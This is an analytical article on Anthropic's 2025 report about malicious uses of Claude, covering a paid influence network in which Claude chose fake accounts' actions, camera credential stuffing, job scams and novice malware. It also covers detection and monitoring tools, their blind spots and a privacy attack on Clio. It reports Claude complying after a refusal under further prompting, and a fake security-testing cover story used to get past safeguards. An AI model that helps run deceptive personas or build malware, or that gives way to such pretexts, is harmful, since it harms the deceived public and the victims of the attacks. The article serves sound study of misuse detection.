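# Anthropic's March 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude

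## What Anthropic published in April 2025, and how it found the accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is a threat report, a company's public account of people who used its product to do harm and how it responded. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude family of AI models, published it on its website on 23 April 2025 as a fairly short post, alongside a separate full report on one of the cases. The post was the first in a series. The work behind such reports is called threat intelligence, which means investigating who is attacking or abusing a system and how, and sharing the findings. The people under investigation are called threat actors, a term that covers anyone who uses a system to do harm, from a state agency to a lone amateur.

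Anthropic described four cases:

- A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X to push clients' political messages, and used Claude to write comments and to choose when each account should like, share, comment or do nothing.
- A skilled developer used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked usernames and passwords of internet-connected security cameras, with the aim of getting into the cameras.
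- Scammers who impersonated hiring managers had Claude turn their clumsy English into fluent messages to job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe.
- A novice with little coding skill used Claude to build malware that would normally take more expertise.

The first of these is an influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic calls it "influence-as-a-service" because the operator apparently ran it as a business. Each fake account had a persona, an invented identity with set opinions and a style. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, credits the findings to the Anthropic researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein.

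Anthropic banned the accounts in all four cases. It reported real-world effects only in the influence case, which involved contact with tens of thousands of real social media accounts. In the other three, it had not confirmed that anyone successfully used the results.

Anthropic drew two "key learnings" from these cases. The first is that users are starting to let frontier models (the most capable ones available) semi-autonomously run complex abuse systems involving many social media bots, which Anthropic expects to see more of as AI agents improve. The second is that generative AI can help less skilled actors advance faster, so they might work at a level that only more technical people reached before. The first lesson is based mostly on the influence operation, and the second on the novice's malware.

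Social media companies had published reports of this kind for some time before Anthropic did. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* follows up one that Meta issued in 2023. OpenAI published its first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, in February 2024. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports.

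Some coverage dated the discoveries to March 2025, but Anthropic's post gives no detection dates. *Incident 1054* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists all four cases as "detected in March", and The Hacker News also placed the discoveries in that month. The "March 2025" at the end of the post's title may just be the name of the edition, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, calls the April post its "March" report. The title therefore doesn't show how long an operation ran before Anthropic noticed it.

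### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic credits the detections to three tools used together: classifiers, Clio and hierarchical summarization. It did not disclose which tool first flagged the activity in any of the four cases, but its researchers had already described how the tools work, individually and together.

A classifier is a model that scores a single request or reply for a specified kind of harm. Anthropic runs classifiers on users' messages and Claude's replies, before or after the reply is sent. They take little compute and suit cases where a single message is enough to reveal the harm.

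They work poorly against the influence operation because each exchange can look harmless on its own. A novelist or a marketing student could ask "would this persona like this post or ignore it?", so the question alone gives no reason to block it. But someone who asks it thousands of times, for a hundred personas that engage with real people's posts on behalf of paying clients, is running an influence operation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a similar example. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Averaging the harm scores of an account's exchanges does not help much. If every exchange scores 0.02 out of 1 (an invented figure), the average after ten thousand exchanges is still 0.02.

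A second weakness of classifiers is that developers train them on harms they have already thought of. There is far too much traffic that the classifiers don't flag for people to read it all, and most of it is private and innocent.

Clio looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain the steps in *Clio*. A model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. K-means, a standard algorithm, then groups the embeddings into clusters. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. The researchers estimate that this costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

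An analyst using Clio doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. In one run, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators looked at the accounts, concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them.

Hierarchical summarization usually examines a single account in depth. A model first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text and images, into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what came of it. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can read them together and write a report on the account's overall behaviour, with a harm rating and citations to representative exchanges. The model has instructions to look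 for a list of known harms and to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. This is how the system picked up attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which its specification did not explicitly cover.

Sumers and colleagues describe how people then review accounts for computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A member of the Safeguards team reads the account-level report and, if it seems to point to a violation, opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Anthropic issues a warning or ban only if the reviewer confirms the violation. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic also does not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio cluster.

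Flagged accounts need a lot of checking because most of them can be innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accounts in a million are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, or 9,999 accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flagged accounts would then be abusive. Banning them all would mean banning 9,999 innocent accounts, and reviewing them all would take a team a very long time.

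A second check with the same error rates, applied to the flagged accounts, would keep 81 of the abusers and about 100 innocent accounts, so nearly half of what reaches a human reviewer would be real abuse. It would also miss nine more abusers, bringing the total missed to 19. These figures are optimistic because they assume the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a security researcher's code, the summarizer may well flag it too.

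In practice, the classifiers' mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation looked. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and job applications, and harmless programming questions that touched on security. These requests resemble the job scam, camera and malware cases, so a flag alone is weaker evidence of misuse in these areas than elsewhere. Probable misses were also concentrated, as in one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes where the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations.

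### What the published tests measured

The figures most likely to be mistaken for a success rate come from February 2025, two months before the threat report. Members of the Safeguards team compared Claude's summaries of computer-use exchanges with the original exchanges, some from real users and some from internal attack exercises. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present, and 98% complete enough.

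These numbers are good for the first step, summarizing a single exchange, but they don't measure the share of abuse that Anthropic catches. Even a perfectly accurate summary of "like this post or ignore it?" describes something harmless, and the figures leave out accounts that nobody examined.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the account-level reports are harder to grade. They call the reports "highly reliable" in practice and mention measuring precision (how many flagged accounts were truly abusive) and recall (how many abusive accounts the system flagged), but they published neither number. The recall figure would need careful reading because reviewers opened the underlying exchanges when the report already looked bad, so an abusive account with a clean report had little chance of counting as a miss. The abuse the team had seen was also mild. Apart from the activity of known testers,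 the worst was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics they had fixed beforehand, and checked whether Clio could recover the topics. It put 94% of the conversations in the correct category out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 categories. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the test data, because Claude is evasive when asked to write such conversations and some of the harmful categories overlapped. That is plausible, but the second test is still closer to threat work.

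Both figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations it has already been given. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single example of extreme misuse. A lone novice writing malware is close to such an event, so another tool or a person probably found that account.

In a privacy audit of 5,000 conversations processed by Clio, a model found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. Those results apply to Clio's ordinary research mode. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, because Anthropic can't ban an account without identifying it.

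In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked the research mode as well, using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats rather than the live system. They showed that an outsider who knows a few facts about a person and can plant conversations in the data could recover that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases. Automated auditing missed major leaks.

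Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and described mitigations it was exploring. It also gave some outside researchers access to the tool in a pilot it presented in August 2026, and reported that third-party testers had failed to reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test the kind of attacker they had in mind.

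Their result shows that users' text can manipulate the models that summarise it, which is a worry for any monitoring that relies on summaries. But the result concerns published statistics, and does not show that Anthropic's search for abusers fails. Sumers and colleagues had anticipated similar manipulation, and kept their summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder.

### How far the "safety net" claim goes

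Anthropic describes its intelligence programme as a "safety net" that finds harms its standard detection misses and adds context about how bad actors use its models. The four cases are evidence that the programme finds some misuse, but people outside the company can't tell from the post how much it misses.

Anthropic mentions banning one "account" in the camera case and gives no number for the other three. It does not report how long any actor worked before the ban or which version of Claude they used, so a reader cannot tell which safeguards they got past. It also gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. A true miss rate is hard to produce because no company has a list of the abusers it failed to find. The time between an account's first harmful request and its ban is much easier to measure, and Anthropic presumably has it in its records.

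Other publications give at least a count. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI put its total at more than 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, a subset of all its bans. These totals are useful, but a rising number of bans can mean either better detection or more abuse.

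By September 2026 Anthropic had become more open about failures. It conceded that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in its account of surveillance by Chinese security bodies. In one case Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic found a political operation in Kenya only after OpenAI passed on a tip. A platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude hid its content by using a zero-retention service, under which the provider does not keep conversations. This is a known gap, because Tamkin and colleagues list trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements among the accounts that Clio leaves out.

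The post's claim that the four cases are "representative of broader patterns" in Anthropic's monitoring also needs care. In the next sentence, the company says it chose them because they clearly illustrate emerging trends. It also mentions other activities that it left out, and calls the influence operation the most novel case it had detected. Cases chosen for clarity and novelty can show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. The presence of one paid political influence operation among the four is therefore not evidence that such operations make up a quarter of all Claude misuse.

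In a 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the cases in it "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel activity it had identified. That wording is about the later cases, but it fits the four from 2025 better than "representative" does.

### What a ban achieves

A ban removes one account's access to one company's models. Anthropic did not report in April 2025 whether any of the four actors came back, but its later cases suggest that some actors return quickly. One operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. After Anthropic banned the platform for life-science researchers in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. That operator also changed the service to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models.

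Some banned actors don't need to return to Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design and build a national phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, and the finished system runs on the client's own machines with local models. The ban interrupted further design and software work but left the platform running. In the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen actors move to open-source models once its safeguards or enforcement caused them too much friction. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes other actors who use several models from the start.

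Bans still slow an actor down, and new accounts cost money and leave traces. Anthropic also uses what it learns from each case to improve its detection. In the Bangladesh case, it built new detections around the operator's habits because it expected the operator to return. An actor who moves to a model on a private machine is harder to deal with, because no AI company sees those conversations and none of the three tools can help.

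## The paid influence operation in which Claude decided what fake accounts should do

Anthropic described the influence operation briefly in its April post and at length in the separate report by Lebedev, Moix and Klein. Most of what follows about the persona records and the clients comes from an article in The Hacker News that summarised and quoted the longer report.

The operator kept a record for each fake account in JSON, a text format that software can easily read and update. Each record tracked the persona's attributes, the account's past activity and the themes it was pushing. This let the operator manage the whole network in a standard way and keep each persona consistent between Facebook and X. The records probably also served as Claude's memory, since a language model does not normally retain information between conversations.

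### One post's path through the system

Suppose a real user in Europe complains on X about an energy bill. The operator's software presumably gives Claude the post and a persona's record. Claude then decides whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, given the client's political aims.

Ignoring a post was useful because an account that reacts to everything is easy to recognise as a bot. When Claude chose to comment, it wrote in the persona's voice and native language. Claude also wrote prompts for two popular image-generation tools and evaluated the resulting pictures. When other users accused an account of being a bot, the operator's instructions were to answer with humour or sarcasm.

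Anthropic did not explain in the report how the software collected posts or how often a person checked Claude's choices. It described the arrangement as semi-autonomous, so people presumably still did some of the work.

As a hypothetical example, if 100 accounts each considered 50 posts a day, someone would have to make 5,000 decisions daily. At 20 seconds each, that would take about 28 hours, or the work of three to four full-time employees, before anyone wrote a comment. This suggests why a business would want to automate these decisions as well as the writing.

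### The clients, and why Anthropic did not name a state

Anthropic's researchers found at least four campaigns that used this system. The Hacker News lists these narratives:

- The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a better place to do business, and European regulation is a problem.
- Energy security matters (for European audiences).
- Cultural identity matters (for Iranian audiences).
- Certain Albanian figures deserve support, and opposition figures in an unnamed European country deserve criticism.
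- Development projects and certain political figures in Kenya deserve support.

Anthropic does not make clear which narratives belonged to the same client. It says only that the clients had different political goals and that all the narrative portfolios concerned places or customers outside the United States.

Anthropic considered the narratives consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that a state was involved. This caution makes sense, since either a government or an investment promoter might pay for messages that praise the UAE's business climate, and a Kenyan politician can hire a firm without state help. An operator's conversations with Claude show what the operator wanted written, but may not reveal who paid for it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic noted that hiring a commercial firm gives the real customer plausible deniability.

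That later report also describes a case with much stronger evidence, in which Anthropic linked an operation to UAE government officials with high confidence. Its confidence came partly from a file of standing instructions the actor had given Claude, which named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who the agency's customers were. Anthropic does not connect either case to the 2025 operator.

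### How new it was

Anthropic's claim of novelty rests mainly on Claude's role in choosing the accounts' actions. Most of the other ingredients were older.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, forecast that language models would make influence operations easier to scale and personalised content cheaper to produce. Operations might also become harder to discover, because a model can write new text each time. The researchers expected more outsourcing as well.

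Paid operators were already using AI by May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) described STOIC, an Israeli company that ran several covert campaigns around the world and posted AI-written comments on Facebook, X and Instagram. Five months later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) described an operation that used a model to write biographies for its fake accounts. The report also mentioned "complex, multi-stage efforts to analyze and reply to social media posts".

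That last phrase comes close to what Anthropic found, but analysing a post in order to reply to it is a narrower task than deciding whether to reply, like, share or do nothing. Anthropic's claim is therefore consistent with these earlier cases if it refers to the choice of action, but not if it refers to AI-run personas or influence for hire.

Even the narrow claim is hard to test. Outside researchers can see that an account liked a post, but not how that was decided, and they can't see decisions to ignore a post. Other operators could have used models this way earlier without anyone noticing.

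In November 2025, Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, published *Cheap Tricks*, a review of a set of well-documented operations by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025). They found that operators had AI create content and personas, often with poor results, such as prompts accidentally left in published articles. They had not yet seen compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign powered by AI. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, since a network of about 100 accounts is fairly small.

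*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a more advanced kind of operation, the AI swarm. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The 2025 operation used persistent identities, pursued shared goals and ran on two platforms, but Anthropic's post does not establish that it adapted in real time or needed little human oversight.

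As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026). They distinguish these swarms from centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and the second description fits this case better.

Anthropic's tests of a later model also suggest this. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of those tests, Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. An older Claude model could still have been useful to the 2025 operator if the operator's software did the organising and Claude answered one narrow question at a time. If so, Anthropic's term for Claude's role, "orchestrator", overstates the model's control.

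### What "engaged with" can mean

Anthropic's main figure for impact is that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This could mean that tens of thousands of people replied to the fake accounts, or only that the fake accounts liked or commented on those people's posts. Under the second reading, if 100 fake accounts each acted on posts by five new people a day, they would "engage with" 30,000 people in 60 days, even if none of those people responded.

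The post gives no number of replies, follows or shares from real users, and outsiders can't count these because Anthropic did not name the fake accounts. Anthropic says that no content went viral, but it reports no measurement of whether anyone changed their mind.

Activity, exposure and persuasion need separate measurements. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social network that records each stage. A fake account publishes a post, the platform makes it visible to some users, and some of those users actually encounter it. A model then judges each encounter, and a fixed rule determines whether the simulated user's belief moves. Finally, the researchers compare the run with a matched one that has no influence operators:

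*Lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with the operators − movement without them*

If support for a policy rises by three points with the fake accounts and two points without them, the lift is one point. The researchers ran configurations of up to 100,000 agents, but they don't treat the results as estimates of real-world persuasion. In their framework, Anthropic's figure falls early in the process. "Engaged with" means that the accounts acted, and may tell us nothing about the later stages.

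### The argument for long-term presence

According to Anthropic, the operator promoted moderate views and aimed for sustained, long-term engagement rather than virality. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's call for new ways to evaluate operations built on "relationship building and community integration". That paper responds by proposing a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI.

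One plausible mechanism, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe, is that people often update their opinions based on what their peers seem to think. Many apparently independent accounts that like and repeat a view could make it look more popular than it is, even if no single post does well. They also cite laboratory research in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. AI can also make propaganda cheaper to produce without making it less believable. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

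The field evidence is weaker. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result but reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that human operators faced.

Operations that did use AI have mostly struggled to find an audience as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant audience increase due to the company's services. Among the cases OpenAI described in October 2024, the one that spread furthest on social media and attracted the most press attention was a hoax about AI use rather than an operation that relied on AI. Even large view counts can mislead. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a network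 of pro-China YouTube channels that had 120 million views but failed to gain organic engagement, with no comments on some videos.

None of this research directly tests the service the 2025 operator was selling. Facebook users can ignore a stranger's comment, unlike participants in a laboratory study, who have agreed to pay attention. The 2016 result is about human-run accounts and may not apply to a persona that talks to the same people for months.

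The best support for Anthropic's view is a later case in its September 2026 report, which describes an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Such an operation could seriously harm a few people without reaching many.

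But the 2025 operator's use of this strategy doesn't show that it worked. Useful evidence would include how many real users replied to the same persona more than once, how many followed it, and how long the accounts lasted. Facebook and X could measure all of this, and Anthropic could have counted some of the replies if the operator passed them to Claude.

### Where the case falls on the Breakout Scale

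Researchers usually rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo created for the Brookings Institution in 2020. According to Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, the scale uses observable evidence of spread so that researchers can compare operations while they are still running. It estimates probable impact and does not measure persuasion. The table lists the six categories with cases that Anthropic rated in September 2026.

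| Category | How far the operation spreads | Anthropic's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political campaign |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Malaysian election platform; French network of fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | UAE-directed operation; fake news in Bangladesh |
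| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

Anthropic's April 2025 post does not rate the influence operation. Category Two is a reasonable estimate from the disclosed facts. The operator used two platforms, which rules out Category One, but there is no public evidence that real communities took up the content.

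OpenAI's practice supports this estimate. In October 2024, OpenAI put all the election-related operations it had disrupted that year in Category Two, including one whose posts sometimes drew replies from real people.

The 2025 operation could arguably also be placed in Category Three, because its accounts targeted several national audiences on both platforms. That depends on whether targeting a community counts as reaching it, and Anthropic's later ratings are not entirely consistent on this. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because there was no evidence of breakout into authentic communities. But it put the UAE-directed operation in Category Three for running across several social media platforms, even though it said it could not confirm broad public attention. If running across several platforms is enough, the 2025 operation might qualify for Category Three too.

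The 2026 cases also show that more accounts do not necessarily mean more reach. The Malaysian platform, which an Istanbul technology company sold as a service, managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The actor used Claude to build dashboards for running the network and a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Users could set how many artificial views a target received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, which came from the operator's own tools.

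The UAE-directed operation ran about 300 fake accounts and received a higher rating. Its operator also used Claude to ghost-write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and to profile 18 members of the European Parliament. In Kenya, a single actor had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same workflow to advertise retail brands. This actor had already decided on the political messages and used Claude mainly to produce more tweets and make them sound more natural.

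Only one operation in the table reached Category Four, and it relied on a single Claude account. Its Russian-speaking operator sent the material to a radio station that broadcast it daily in the Central African Republic. Local news outlets also carried it. Across the nine influence cases in the September 2026 report, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people where state media distributed it.

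## What Claude added in the camera-password, job-scam and malware cases

Nearly everything Anthropic published about the camera-password, job-scam and malware cases is about what people asked Claude to do. This makes it harder to tell how much Claude's help mattered in these cases than in the influence operation, which left traces on Facebook and X.

### The camera passwords

The skilled developer in the camera case also had good sources of stolen data. Anthropic says the actor's system drew on commercial platforms for breach data and private communities that trade stealer logs, which are files of passwords and other data taken from infected computers.

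Anthropic classes this case as credential stuffing, in which an attacker automatically tries leaked usernames and passwords on other systems. This works because people often reuse passwords, and even a low success rate can give access to many accounts. If, hypothetically, one pair in a thousand worked, a list of 500,000 pairs would open 500 accounts.

The attacker needed a list of leaked logins and a list of devices to try them on, and Claude helped with both. It rewrote the attacker's open-source scraping toolkit to make it easier to maintain, and wrote scripts to collect target web addresses. It also helped build a system for processing posts from stealer-log groups on Telegram, and improved the search features.

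A security company might do much of the same work to warn customers about leaked passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the techniques are "dual use" and says it judged them by the full context, an attempt to get into other people's cameras.

Users can fake that context, though. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who gave Claude a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic now sends higher-risk dual-use requests through a verification programme for people who do defensive security work, which should make it less reliant on what users say about themselves.

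Anthropic does not know whether the 2025 actor got into any cameras. In September 2026, it described a later case in which a Russian-speaking espionage actor exploited flaws in camera streaming services and gained access to victims' live video.

### The job scam

The scammers posed as hiring managers from real companies to try to get applicants' personal information. They had Claude rewrite their clumsy English, make their job offers more convincing, prepare interview questions and format messages.

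Anthropic calls the rewriting "real-time language sanitization" and argues that it makes the messages seem more legitimate. That is plausible, since clumsy writing from a supposed recruiter is a common warning sign. But many of the targets in Eastern Europe probably read English as a second language and may not have noticed small mistakes.

Anthropic does not say how many people the scammers contacted or how many replies they received, and it confirmed no successful scams. Its reports on later fraud cases include better figures on reach. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of deceptive dating apps, talking with at least 25,000 people.

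### The novice's malware

The novice worked on two tools. One was for doxing (finding and exposing someone's private information). It began as a basic toolkit, probably obtained ready-made, and later gained facial recognition and dark-web scanning. The other was a malware builder, which began as a generator of simple scripts and grew into a graphical interface for making malicious files that could avoid detection and keep access to an infected computer.

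Anthropic argues from this that AI can "flatten the learning curve" for malicious actors. Building such a tool normally requires learning to program and learning how security software works, and many would-be criminals never get that far. If a model supplies that knowledge on request, more people can attempt serious attacks, and petty offenders can move on to them sooner.

Anthropic describes the builder's output as "undetectable" but does not report testing it against security software. It also has not confirmed that anyone used the malware.

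### Help, need and harm

The post conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether Claude helped, whether the actor could have managed without it, and whether anyone was harmed.

| Case | Did Claude help? | Could the actor have managed without it? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera passwords | Yes, with upkeep, scripts and search | Probably, though perhaps more slowly | Unknown |
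| Job scam | Yes, with fluent English and interview material | Probably, with another language tool or a fluent accomplice | Unknown |
| Novice's malware | Yes, if the tools worked | Possibly not, but the public evidence can't settle it | Unknown |

The usual term for what AI adds is uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic defined it both as a boost in capability and as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. It looks for uplift in an operation's speed, scale and depth. But capability and harm can come apart, since the novice could have gained a lot of ability and harmed nobody. It is clearer to define uplift by what the actor achieved:

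*Uplift = what the actor achieved with AI − what the same actor would have achieved without it*

Chat logs provide some evidence of what an actor achieved with Claude. Nobody can observe what the actor would have achieved without it, so investigators have to estimate that from the actor's earlier work, their mistakes and the other tools available to them.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models nine cyber risk scenarios, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Uplift can increase either number. Claude could help the camera actor, an existing attacker, make more attempts, while the novice matters mainly as a possible new attacker.

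A finished tool in a chat log is weak evidence that the user needed Claude or that the tool caused harm. Code can look complete and still fail on a real computer. Professional programmers often ask Claude for code they could write themselves, so asking for help doesn't prove that a user lacked the skill. The novice also seems to have started with someone else's toolkit, so such tools were available elsewhere.

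In Anthropic's defence, its investigators saw the tools develop over time, which reveals more about how much help the novice needed than a finished program would. If the novice asked elementary questions and couldn't fix simple errors, it would be reasonable to infer that they needed Claude's help. Anthropic may have seen exchanges like that, but its post doesn't describe any.

### Later cases with evidence from outside the chats

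Anthropic documented a similar case more fully in August 2025. A UK-based criminal used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The criminal then offered the ransomware to other criminals in packages costing $400 to $1,200.

Anthropic found the sales posts on criminal forums, including an initial offer dated 17 January 2025 and some with video demonstrations. It also published a technical analysis in which it described the ransomware as capable. The posts are good evidence that this actor tried to make money from the code, but nobody has shown that the novice did. They don't establish that anyone bought or used a package, and Anthropic reports no victims.

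The evidence that the seller needed Claude is less clear. In a summary of the case, Anthropic writes that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI". In the next sentence, it says without hedging that the seller could not build or troubleshoot the core components without Claude. Anthropic presumably based this on the seller's questions and mistakes, but did not publish the exchanges.

Heavy use of Claude doesn't prove that someone needed it. The August report also describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but still used Claude to write much of their malware. Anthropic found this developer with Clio, so that tool can sometimes lead to a single malware author.

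Samples of the developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, and Anthropic considered them a sign of possible active use. Malware authors also upload their own files to see whether scanners catch them, so the uploads don't prove that the malware infected anyone.

The August report's best comparison for judging whether misusers needed Claude comes from North Korean operatives who fraudulently obtained remote technology jobs. Before language models, workers in this scheme went through years of specialised training. Anthropic found that the operatives who used Claude apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without it. This gives some idea of what the scheme required before AI, but it compares different people, and North Korea might have begun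 using less-trained workers anyway.

### Evidence from 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify the activity of 832 banned cyber accounts in Anthropic's data from March 2025 to March 2026. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, 560 of the accounts (67.3%) sought help with malware, as the novice had. Only 54 used AI for lateral movement, which is moving deeper into a network after breaking in.

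The researchers also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most of these accounts were probably medium risk, since fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in an earlier version of the dataset rated high or critical, according to security practitioner Munera (2026) in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

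Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled actors sought help with about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled with about 20.

This fits the argument about a flatter learning curve. If attackers' own skill still determined what they could attempt with AI, the gap between novices and experts should be wider. But the study counts what people used Claude for, and a novice who asks about 16 techniques may not be able to carry out all of them.

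Anthropic selected accounts for which it had enough detail, so they may not resemble the other accounts it banned, let alone the attackers it missed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, but they also point to a shift towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered, which better detection alone would not obviously produce.

Anthropic did the scoring itself, and Claude graded each actor's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Skill is hard to judge this way because an expert may write short, careless requests and a novice may paste in advanced code. Random errors in the grades would lower the measured correlation between skill and risk, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.28.

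### How the risk score treats a case with no known victim

The score has three parts. Threat (0–35 points) covers the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. AI contribution (0–35), which the researchers call "vulnerability", covers how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the interface allows automation. Impact (0–30) covers actual or potential consequences.

Suppose the novice gets 21 points for threat and 28 for AI contribution, and 0 for impact because nobody has identified a victim. These values are invented. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply the three factors, which here means turning each into a fraction of its maximum. Anthropic's 2026 method adds the points:

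*Multiplied: 21/35 × 28/35 × 0/30 = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0 = 0*

*Added: 21 + 28 + 0 = 49 out of 100*

Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case like this would stay visible. Their example is someone who clearly intends harm and builds working malware but has no known victims yet. Addition makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, because a team that waited for a victim would often act too late. But the result measures concern, and the researchers say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

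The multiplied score also drops to zero only if "no known victim" counts as "no impact". Anthropic's impact score includes potential consequences, so an investigator might give the novice 12 points for impact rather than zero. The multiplied score would then be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192, or about 19 out of 100, and the added score would be 61.

Neither method measures uplift. With invented scores of 32 for threat, 5 for AI contribution and 25 for impact, an expert who got little from Claude would total 62 and rank above the novice. The AI part of the score covers what the model could enable, without subtracting what the actor could have done anyway.

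### Faster work or new attacks

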